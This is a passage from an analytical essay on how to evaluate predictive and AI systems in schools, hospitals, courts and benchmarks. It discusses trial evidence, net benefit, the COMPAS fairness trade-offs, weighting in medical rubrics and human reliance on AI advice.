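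Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data, including test scores and absences, and a second only on facts about the school and district, such as size, budget and average income. From about 40,000 students not used in training, they selected the 11% least likely to graduate according to each model. The on-time graduation rate was 61% among students selected using the first model and 68% among those selected using the second.

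The first model is more accurate, but they argue that the difference hardly matters. Help that raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points is wasted only on students whose chance is already above 95%, and neither group includes many of them. Targeting by school would also be cheaper and would allow measures such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts.

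The argument depends on the help working about equally well for every student who is not already almost certain to graduate. If tutoring mainly benefits students who have failed mathematics, a school needs to know who they are. Targeting by district also misses struggling students at good schools. About 10% of the test students fell outside the second model's group even though the first model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues based their analysis on past records and did not test it in schools. They also warn against applying it without further research to places that may be very different socially and geographically, such as New York City.

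The state withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, Wisconsin DPI wrote that it wanted to explore tools that meet the current needs of staff and students, and it did not mention the study. In August 2026 the scores were still unavailable.

### Georgia State's advisers

At Georgia State University, a programme called MAAPS gave a dedicated adviser to low-income students and those who were the first in their family to attend college. The adviser made a degree plan with each student and stepped in when a data system raised an alert. Most of these advisers had 150 students or fewer, far below the usual load. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the programme. After six years, 68% of the students assigned to it at Georgia State had graduated, compared with 61% of those who had only the ordinary advisers.

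But Georgia State was one of 11 universities in the trial. Across all 11, with 10,037 students, 70% of each group graduated. Poor execution is unlikely to explain the lack of difference, since Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of a randomized controlled trial*, a review by one of the trial's funders, judged the trial well conducted.

Georgia State's gain in graduation is probably real, though the estimate of seven points may well be too high. The p-value there was 0.018. If the programme had no effect anywhere, the chance of at least one graduation result that extreme among 11 universities would be 1 − 0.982¹¹, or 18%. But there are reasons besides this result to single out Georgia State. It led the project, its own earlier advising reform had inspired the programme, and it alone ran the programme for six years, while the others stopped after three. The programme's effect there also differed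 significantly from its effect elsewhere.

The Georgia State and Wisconsin results are also compatible with similar effects. Georgia State's p-value of 0.018 implies a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 13 points, which overlaps almost completely with Wisconsin's −2 to 12. Because Georgia State randomised, it has better evidence that its programme had an effect, but the estimates do not show that the effect was larger than Wisconsin's.

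The results also do not show that prediction caused the gain. The students got an adviser, a plan and alerts together, and *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) notes that the programme identified students to support through advising meetings as well as through the warning system. Separating the effect of the alerts from that of the advising would have required a third group with the same advisers and no alerts. The gain was concentrated among Black students, whose graduation rate rose from 55% to 70%. Rossman and colleagues found that these students had also received a relatively large amount of advising.

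### What hospitals know about patients' outcomes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI by December 2025. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every one:

| | Devices | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
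| Trial results posted in the register | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome was patients' health or daily functioning | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or another proxy for health, and companies sponsored 32. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

The census probably misses some evidence. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed a trial that a university hospital ran after a device came on the market. Even if the census found only a tenth of the trials, more than 97% of devices would still lack a trial of patients' outcomes. Much of the gap is due to the rules. Most of these devices reached the market because the maker showed that they were "substantially equivalent" to an older device, which may never have had a trial either. Insurers then pay for authorised devices whether or not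 patients do better.

The evidence from breast screening is much stronger. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to this standard process or to screening supported by AI. In the second group, AI was used to choose whether one or two radiologists read the images and to help them detect cancers. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds because screening missed them or they grew quickly.

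The final results came out in early 2026. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* announced this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial does not establish that. The rates work out at about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and the interval allows for anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. By the formula above, proving a reduction of 12% would take around 600,000 women per group. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to check that AI support is not worse than standard reading by more than a margin fixed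 in advance, and it passed. For a country short of radiologists that is a valuable result, because it means that one reader can safely replace two for some mammograms. The higher detection rate is good news as well, with the reservation that some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. Whether fewer women die is a question for much longer follow-up.

A study of a hospital warning system measured deaths directly. The Epic Deterioration Index is a score that updates every 15 minutes from a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments. Eleven hospitals in New Jersey set it to call a rapid-response team automatically when a patient reached the highest risk category. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the launch to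 18.6% after it. Call-outs rose from 25.3% of hospital stays to 37.5%. The results appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2026.

A fall of 4.5 percentage points is so large that it warrants some suspicion in a before-and-after comparison. The odds of dying fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, so some of the raw improvement probably came from a healthier mix of patients. Adjustment can only account for recorded differences. The hospitals had also trained staff and changed how alerts reached them. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

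*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a regression discontinuity study of the same index, gives some support. It covered 9,938 patients in one academic hospital, where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. Alerts were associated with a 10.4-point reduction in escalations, defined as a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

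The two studies define success differently. In New Jersey, the system was meant to save lives by prompting more rapid-response calls, whereas the 2024 study counted each call as a bad outcome that the system should prevent. Each definition makes sense for its own workflow, but a hospital could present either a rise or a fall in calls as an improvement. Fewer deaths are an improvement under either definition, so the cluster-randomised trial of nurses' notes, which measured deaths, is the most convincing evidence for warning systems of this kind.

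### Language models in clinics and classrooms

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested an assistant built on one of OpenAI's language models. The assistant reads what the clinician enters during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a likely serious mistake. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians with and without the assistant across 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant.

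At first, clinicians with the AI tool left about as many red warnings unresolved as visits by colleagues without it would have triggered. The model did not change, and the rate fell substantially only after Penda coached staff and followed up on how they used the tool.

Patients' reports were less clear. In the group with the assistant, 3.8% said they did not feel better afterwards, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting a gap that small would take about 25,000 patients per group, more than Penda had. The study does not show that patients became healthier, although fewer errors on paper should lead to that. OpenAI helped run the study, which tested its own product.

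Microsoft's results look far more dramatic. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in Science in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

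This is a better test than a multiple-choice exam, because the system has to decide what to find out next. It is strong evidence that AI can now diagnose better than generalists when both get their information this way. But no one was treated, and simulated patients don't leave before a blood test or forget to mention a medicine. The study also compares AI with physicians, while most clinics would be choosing between physicians with AI and physicians without it. Penda's 16% comes from the comparison those clinics face, so a health ministry deciding what to buy should give it more weight than Microsoft's 47-point gap.

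In education, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of *Tutor CoPilot*, which suggests replies for human tutors to use during online lessons. The trial involved 900 tutors and 1,800 school students. Students whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. The assistant cost about $20 per tutor per year. Tutors who used it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, which may explain the gain. Mastery of a topic straight after a lesson is a real but modest measure of learning. It does not show how much students will remember later, or how the tutors would do if they lost the assistant.

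### Are trials too slow for AI?

The first women joined the MASAI trial in April 2021, and the final results came out in early 2026. Developers now replace language models every few months. A sceptic could fairly say that trial results describe a product no longer in use by the time they are published, and that patients have meanwhile gone without something better.

The delay is avoidable for some systems, such as the New Jersey alerts. If they really cut deaths from 23.1% to 18.6%, a trial that randomised individual patients would have needed about 1,300 per group, or roughly a ninth of the patients in the actual study. Randomising by ward would have required more patients, but the 11 hospitals had enough. The hospitals could also have introduced the alerts in random order, a few hospitals at a time. Trials are slow mainly when the outcome is rare or takes years to appear, as with interval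 cancers and graduation.

Another reply is to test the workflow and treat the model as a replaceable part. The trial protocol specifies who sees the output, how they must respond to it and which checks a new model must pass before it is used. The result then applies to any assistant of at least the same quality used in the same way, so a new version does not make it obsolete. This is sensible if most of the benefit comes from the workflow, as O'Mahony believes. It is riskier for language models, because an update can change their errors without changing their benchmark scores, as happened with the models tuned for warmth.

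Rolling randomisation deals with that risk more directly. The organisation runs the trial continuously, keeping a small random share of wards or cases on the previous version, or on no AI where that is still acceptable. It adds each new model as another group. It has to compare outcomes within the same month, since patients in January differ from patients in July. The method also suits a staged launch, where some sites have to wait anyway.

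The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference being measured, so if a new version improves on the old one by a third as much as the first version improved on having no AI, the comparison needs nine times as many patients. A hospital group can find out within months whether AI still helps its patients, but deaths alone will rarely show whether this spring's model is better than last autumn's. To choose between versions, the group will have to rely on faster measures, such as the error reviews at Penda, and on fixed tests.

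## How to weigh errors, benefits and people

A hospital that chooses between two alarms has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to find one more ill patient. If nobody discusses this, the choice of summary score decides it, because every such score assigns weights to missed patients and false alarms.

Accuracy weighs misses and false alarms equally, while sensitivity ignores false alarms. The F1 score, popular in machine learning, leaves out correct all-clears and weighs misses and false alarms equally. Van Calster and colleagues judged their 32 measures by two standards. The first is that a model's expected score should be best when it gives the correct probabilities. The second is that the measure should either be purely statistical or properly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures met both standards, and F1 was the only one that met neither.

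The same issue arises when a language model grades answers against a checklist. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), such graders typically give each of the K criteria a weight of 1/K. This seemingly neutral choice makes a polite tone count as much as a correct dose.

### From the cost of a false alarm to a threshold

Suppose a patient has a probability p of being ill. Treating an ill patient does an amount of good B compared with missing the illness, and treating a healthy patient does an amount of harm H. Treatment is worthwhile on average if

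p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal when p/(1 − p) = H/B. The p that solves this equation is the action threshold, the lowest risk at which acting makes sense. If a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, H/B is 1/4 and the threshold is 20%.

The calculation can also be done in reverse, using the risk at which someone would act to work out how they weigh the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would want a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk, implicitly considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Most people find it easier to answer a question about risk than to put a number on the harm of a biopsy.

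Now take n patients. A system with TP true alarms and FP false alarms does TP × B − FP × H of good in total. Dividing by n × B gives the net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Net benefit is measured in true alarms per patient. A net benefit of 0.05 is worth as much as finding 50 ill people among 1,000 with no false alarms.

### Two alarms and the patients they suit

Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. Alarm A finds 80 of them and Alarm B finds 60, but A also raises five times as many false alarms:

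| | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 80 | 60 |
| False alarms | 150 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 83% | 93% |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 10% | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 30% | 0.016 | 0.047 |

At 10%, a false alarm does 1/9 as much harm as a true alarm does good, so A's net benefit is 0.080 − 0.150/9, or 0.063. At 30%, the fraction rises to 3/7, and B's net benefit is much higher than A's. A finds 20 more ill patients than B but raises 120 more false alarms, or six for each extra patient. A and B therefore tie when p/(1 − p) is 1/6, so p is 1/7, or about 14%.

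Ranking systems by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by net benefit at a threshold of 50%. A hospital that buys B for its 93% accuracy has implicitly decided to treat only patients who are more likely to be ill than not, which would be a strange policy for a serious disease with a mild treatment.

A hospital could also buy no alarm and treat everyone or no one. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a test for comparing an alarm with these two options. An alarm is better than treating no one if the share of flagged patients who are ill is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the share of unflagged patients who are ill is below it. Of the patients A flags, 35% are ill, compared with 2.6% of the rest, so A is worth having only at thresholds between 2.6% and 35%. For B, the range is 4.4% to 67%.

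At its threshold of 10%, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX gave 414 true alarms and 164 false alarms among 894 women, a net benefit of 0.443. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.428. The difference is equivalent to finding about 14 extra tumours per 1,000 women, which is useful but smaller than one might expect from an AUC of 0.91. Nearly half the women had a malignant tumour, so operating on all of them was already a fairly good policy.

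A decision curve plots net benefit against a range of thresholds. For a model that outputs probabilities, the alarm cut-off moves with the threshold, so the counts of true and false alarms change too. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference", since a patient who worries more about missing a disease belongs further left.

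The curves are most useful when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models of prostate cancer risk. One had the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, and a clinic cannot tell from either fact which model to use. Net benefit takes both into account, because a clinic using a model that ranks patients well but overstates their risk will send some of them for biopsies they would not have wanted.

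### Risk, need and gain

Net benefit gives every true alarm the same value, whichever patient it concerns. This equal weighting is also a choice, and it is often questionable when help is scarce.

Suppose an employment office has two places in a coaching programme and four applicants. The office somehow knows each applicant's chance of still being out of work in a year, with and without coaching:

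| | Out of work in a year, without coaching | With coaching | Gain | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 87% | 3 points | €1,500 |
| Ben | 80% | 75% | 5 points | €700 |
| Carla | 60% | 45% | 15 points | €800 |
| Dan | 50% | 20% | 30 points | €1,700 |

If the office helps those at highest risk, it picks Ana and Ben. If it helps the worst off, meaning those with the least money now, it picks Ben and Carla. If it helps those who gain most, it picks Dan and Carla. Over 100 such groups of four, these choices would put an expected 8, 20 and 45 extra people in work, respectively.

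Choosing by gain gets the most people into work, but it gives a place to Dan, who has the highest income and an even chance of finding a job without coaching. It also requires estimating how much coaching helps different kinds of people, which takes a trial or something close to one. A model trained on past unemployment can fill in only the first column. Many agencies therefore help people at high risk and assume that those people also gain the most, though Ana gains almost nothing.

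An office may reasonably decide that a job matters more to a poor household, and multiply each gain by a weight. Ben would come before Dan only if a job for Ben counted more than six times as much as one for Dan, while Carla would need a weight of just over two. Writing the numbers down lets people debate them. It may also show that Ben needs a different kind of help, such as money, because coaching does so little for him.

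Real priority rules are rarely this simple. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a study of how US agencies rank applicants for housing vouchers. The agencies' categories mixed old ideas about the "deserving poor" with local ties and health needs, and no one had formally specified which housing outcome the ranking should improve. A model trained to predict one outcome, such as homelessness, would replace that mixture with a single goal. This could be an improvement, but it would change policy and should be scrutinized like any other policy change.

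### Better predictions or more places

An office that misses many people in need could buy a better model or hire more advisers. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, work out when each is the better investment. They define the worst off by the outcome itself, for example the 15% of jobseekers who stay unemployed longest, and measure what share of this group the office reaches. Their prediction-access ratio is

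(extra share reached by adding places) / (extra share reached by improving predictions)

If the ratio is 2, a step in capacity does twice as much good as a step in prediction, and the office should add places unless they cost more than twice as much as the step in prediction. In a purely theoretical 2024 paper, Perdomo introduced the ratio for programmes that aim to raise average welfare. The newer work adapts it to finding people in need and tests it on real records.

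The mathematical model measures the quality of predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that they account for. Better prediction is most valuable when R² is close to zero, because almost any information helps, or when R² is close to one and the office has exactly enough places, so it only needs to perfect the list. In between, capacity usually matters more. A small increase in capacity helps at least as much as an equal increase in R² when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and there are no more places than people in that group.

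Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then trained a model on German administrative records covering 274,515 jobseekers. It reached an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. Of 1,000 jobseekers, about 150 would stay out of work for more than a year. If the office screened the 100 with the longest predicted unemployment, it would find 42 of these 150. It would find 84 if it screened 250, and it would need to screen about 400 to find three quarters of the 150.

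Perfect predictions would give all of the first 100 places to people in the target group, so prediction can matter a great deal in principle. But an office can't buy perfect predictions, while it can hire advisers. It also may not need a complex model. A four-level decision tree, short enough to print on one sheet, reduced the share reached by only 1% to 8%. Similarly, Perdomo's earlier work in Wisconsin found that targeting whole schools could do almost as well as using individual scores.

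A point of R² and a point of capacity are not directly comparable, so a ratio above 1 is not enough to choose between them without knowing what each costs. The argument also assumes that flagging the wrong person does no harm, which is reasonable for an invitation to meet an adviser. In a fraud unit, more capacity would mean investigating more innocent families, and the calculation would have to include that harm.

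### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

In courts, false alarms can cost people their freedom. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been arrested again within two years. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treat a score of 5 or more as a higher-risk label:

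| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, higher-risk label | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low-risk label | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk label | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low-risk label | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders with a low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
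| Higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, both cited correct numbers but disagreed about whether the tool was biased. ProPublica concluded that it was, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe replied that the label meant about the same for both groups, since roughly 60% of those who received it in each group reoffended.

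Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings go together. If b is a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags, then

FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. Take two groups of 1,000 people, in which 500 and 300 reoffend:

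| | Group X | Group Y, flag means the same | Group Y, same error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 350 | 210 | 210 |
| Flagged and do not reoffend | 150 | 90 | 210 |
| Flagged people who reoffend (PPV) | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Reoffenders missed (FNR) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Non-reoffenders flagged (FPR) | 30% | 13% | 30% |

A similar conflict exists for the scores themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, ask for calibration in each group and also for equal average scores, across groups, among people who reoffend and among people who don't. Call these two averages x and y. In a calibrated score, a group's average score equals its base rate, so b = bx + (1 − b)y. Rearranged, this is

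y = (1 − x) × b/(1 − b)

Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this equation with the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Groups can approximately meet the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or their base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on the source of the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks unaided.

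*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) shows that a calibrated score can sometimes produce equal error rates at one particular cut-off, so the common summary of the theorem, "calibration and equal error rates are incompatible", is slightly too strong. The last column of the table is an example. If flagged people in Group X are given a score of 70% and the others 30%, and those in Group Y 50% and 16%, each score matches the share of people with that score who reoffend, and a cut-off of 40% produces the same error rates in both groups. The theorem still holds because the average score of reoffenders differs between the groups (58% in Group X and 40% in Group Y).

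In this example, equality gives Group Y 120 more false alarms than in the middle column, and the tool catches no additional reoffenders. Reich and Vijaykumar's method looks for the most accurate scores that meet both conditions, and more informative data reduces the accuracy lost. On the COMPAS data, the method removed the gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. But the scores have to take group membership into account, which raises legal questions when the groups are defined by race.

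Which measure should have priority depends on what happens to the people who get the label. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased for the sentencer and biased for the defendant. If a label leads to detention, non-reoffenders who receive it are wronged, so the FPR matters most. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are instead used to decide who gets extra support. In those cases, the people the tool misses lose out.

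Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders whom it had not followed for the full two years, while dropping comparable people who did not reoffend. Correcting this flaw lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. It hardly changes the error rates that ProPublica relied on, but it does change the PPVs that Northpointe relied on. All these figures are based on arrests, so they share the problems of using arrests as a proxy for reoffending.

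Chouldechova also cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. By the formula for the action threshold, a court should act at a risk of 28% if the ratio is 2.6, and at 6% if it is 15. In ProPublica's data, 31% of defendants with low scores reoffended, and Barenstein's correction cannot bring that below 6%. By Hoessly's test, a court that accepted a ratio of 15 should therefore ignore COMPAS and treat every defendant as high-risk. Hardly anyone would accept this if it meant jail, so a ratio of 15 probably leaves out much of the harm of detention. Working out which decisions a ratio implies is a good way to check whether people really accept it.

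### Who sets the weights

Experts set the weights in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how language models answer health questions. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A conversation's score is the total points the answer receives divided by the total positive points available. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the overall score is the plain average across conversations, and that a negative average counts as zero.

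*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces some of the criteria for scoring answers to a question from someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer gets 9 points for direct advice on posture and relief, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not recommending professional help if headaches, tingling, weakness or numbness develop. All else equal, an answer that suggests less texting and more calls but omits the warning scores one point more than an answer that gives the warning but not the suggestion. Many doctors would surely rank these the other way round.

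Other benchmarks use penalties to prevent this. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents summarise medical evidence, deducts 6 points for one fabricated citation and awards 5 for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right. *WHBench* (2026), on women's health, deducts 5 points for failing a safety criterion and only 1 for poor formatting.

A small scoring adjustment can change which model ranks first. Longer answers tend to satisfy more criteria, so some evaluators subtract points for length. After such a deduction, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives its own model 25 and GPT-5.6 Sol 41 on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. KMed-31B's answers were about 2,400 characters longer on average, which lowers its score by 19 points relative to GPT-5.6 Sol at the stated rate. Without the deduction, KMed-31B would have come out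 slightly ahead. *MDIA* (2026) advises caution about this correction because the right length is harder to judge in a clinical setting. It also notes that OpenAI sells models that compete on HealthBench, its own benchmark, and published only aggregate results for the professional version.

Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, so replacing a few physicians would help little. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Evaluators can therefore reduce some of the disagreement by writing fuller cases.

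Language models can also generate weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a model to compare criteria in pairs and pick the more important one. The resulting weights were up to 5.79% better than equal weights at predicting which of two answers people preferred. But the paper warns that a model may lack the knowledge to do this in specialised fields such as healthcare.

**Surveys** can collect the views of the people who bear the consequences. A hospital could ask patients at what risk of cancer they would want a biopsy, or how many unnecessary biopsies they would accept to find one cancer. The two questions are mathematically equivalent, so asking both is an easy way to check whether people understood them. Averaging the answers is risky. If half the patients say 5% and half say 30%, the average is 17.5%. Alarm B is better at that threshold, but Alarm A would serve half the patients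 better.

**Deliberation** gives affected people time to learn how a system fails before they say what matters. Microsoft developed PeopleLens, a headset that tells blind children who is near them, partly in this way. Its face recognition model had scored above 90% for accuracy, but the whole system recognised only 10% of people in realistic footage. *Assessing AI system performance* describes how the team moved to a scorecard of ten metrics based on what users needed, and how parents and teachers compared versions side by side. Missed faces mattered little, because a child could look up and try again. Announcing people who had already left was very confusing, so the team gave more attention to repeated false identifications. A survey about "accuracy" would not have uncovered this difference. The weakness of deliberation is that a small group may not represent the thousands of people a benefits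 office serves.

**Law** usually sets limits and definitions rather than exact weights. German law counts people as long-term unemployed after one year, which determines whom a risk model should identify, and other countries use different thresholds. Voters can also reject a tool altogether, as Californians did when they voted down a proposal to replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessment, after advocacy groups raised concerns about inaccuracy and bias. A vote has more legitimacy than a consultant's estimate, but a yes-or-no vote on a whole proposal doesn't establish how many wrongful detentions a court should accept.

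### One total, a range or a minimum

All these methods can produce a single number, and a critic could object that it hides people's disagreements. For example, two people who want different alarms would see only that one alarm scored 0.063.

One remedy is to report results for a range of weights. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* fixed its range in advance at thresholds from 5% to 30%, which means a missed cancer counts 19 to 2.3 times as much as an unnecessary referral. If one system is best across the whole range, people who disagree about the weights can still agree on the system. For Alarms A and B the lines cross at 14%, so the choice depends on whether finding one more ill patient is worth six false alarms. People can answer that question, although no statistical method will remove the conflict.

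Averaging over the range would bring the problem back, because the average depends on the weight given to each threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues that a plain average of net benefit has no clear interpretation, and offers a related measure that has one.

The other remedy is to set a minimum standard that success elsewhere cannot offset. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, grades each answer on 30 yes-or-no criteria and gives no credit unless the answer meets at least 10. A qualifying answer that meets s criteria scores (s − 9)/21. The best model, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of all criteria but scored 32.9% under this rule.

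Most of that gap comes from how the score is calculated, though Zheng and colleagues present it as evidence that many answers collect scattered points without covering enough. An answer that meets 16 of the 30 criteria, well above the minimum, still falls from 53% to 33%. Their count of near misses is better evidence. Across 11 models and 2,500 cases, 2,608 answers, or about 9%, met eight or nine criteria and scored zero.

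The minimum of 10 is also weakly justified as a safety standard. The researchers based it on the average number of criteria met by 285 physician-written answers, but the median answer met nine, so at least half of these answers would have scored zero. Since all criteria count equally, an answer could pass while missing a dangerous drug interaction. Zheng and colleagues say that the threshold does not test clinical safety, and they leave weighting criteria by severity to future work.

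A minimum standard is an extreme kind of weight, because it makes a criterion all-important below the threshold and irrelevant above it. If a hospital insists on finding at least 75% of ill patients, it must choose Alarm A, however many false alarms that brings. If it allows at most 50 false alarms per 1,000 patients, it must choose Alarm B. If it applies both rules, it can choose neither. Minimum standards therefore make most sense for errors that almost everyone considers unacceptable, such as invented citations or advice that could kill. Everything else is better judged using a range of weights.

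Whichever approach an evaluator takes, publishing the underlying counts takes almost no effort. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds from 5% to 30%. A reader who disagrees with the authors' weights can use such counts to redo the calculation with different ones.

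## How the people who use a system change

Calculating an alarm's net benefit means assuming that staff treat every patient it flags and nobody else. In practice, staff ignore some alarms, and after a few months with a system they may examine patients differently even when it is switched off. Benchmarks leave out these effects, and *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls this arguably their biggest weakness. To find out how well a ward will diagnose patients, an evaluator has to test the doctors and the system together, and compare the result with the doctors alone and, where possible, the system alone.

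Reliance is how much people follow a system's advice. They over-rely if they follow it too often and under-rely if they don't follow it often enough. A person and a system achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either would alone. A tool can be worth buying without meeting that standard, since a clinic may only need its doctors to do better than they did without it.

### An ideal decision-maker as the yardstick

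Many researchers measure reliance with hindsight, counting over-reliance whenever a person accepted wrong advice and under-reliance whenever a person rejected correct advice. But people have to choose before they know the answer, and a sensible choice can turn out badly. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each is right in cases of that kind, and picks the one more likely to be right.

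Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether 1,000 X-rays show a fracture. Alone, the doctor is right about 750 and the AI about 850. They agree on 700 X-rays and are right about 650 of those. On the other 300 they disagree, so exactly one of them is right:

| Image | Disagreements | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Blurred | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on sharp images and the doctor on blurred ones, and gets 650 + 170 + 70 = 890 right. Always following the AI gets 850 right, so teamwork can add at most 40 correct answers.

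Reed and Stone are two real doctors whose unaided answers match those above. Reed follows the AI in 140 disagreements about sharp images and 60 about blurred ones. Stone follows it in 180 about sharp images and 90 about blurred ones. Within each type of image, their choices are unrelated to whether the doctor or the AI is right.

| | Disagreements in which the AI's answer wins | X-rays right | Wrong AI answers accepted | Right AI answers rejected |
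|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker | 200 | 890 | 30 | 30 |
| Reed | 200 | 824 | 63 | 63 |
| Stone | 270 | 840 | 90 | 20 |
| Always follow the AI | 300 | 850 | 100 | 0 |

The last two columns, the hindsight count, are a poor guide. Even the ideal decision-maker makes 60 "wrong" choices. Someone who always follows the AI accepts the most wrong answers but still does better than Reed or Stone. An evaluator could conclude from Stone's 90 wrong acceptances that Stone should trust the AI less, or from the 850 that Stone should trust it more.

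Guo and colleagues avoid this contradiction by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose the cases. They define the reliance level as

γ = P(person follows the AI | person and AI disagree)

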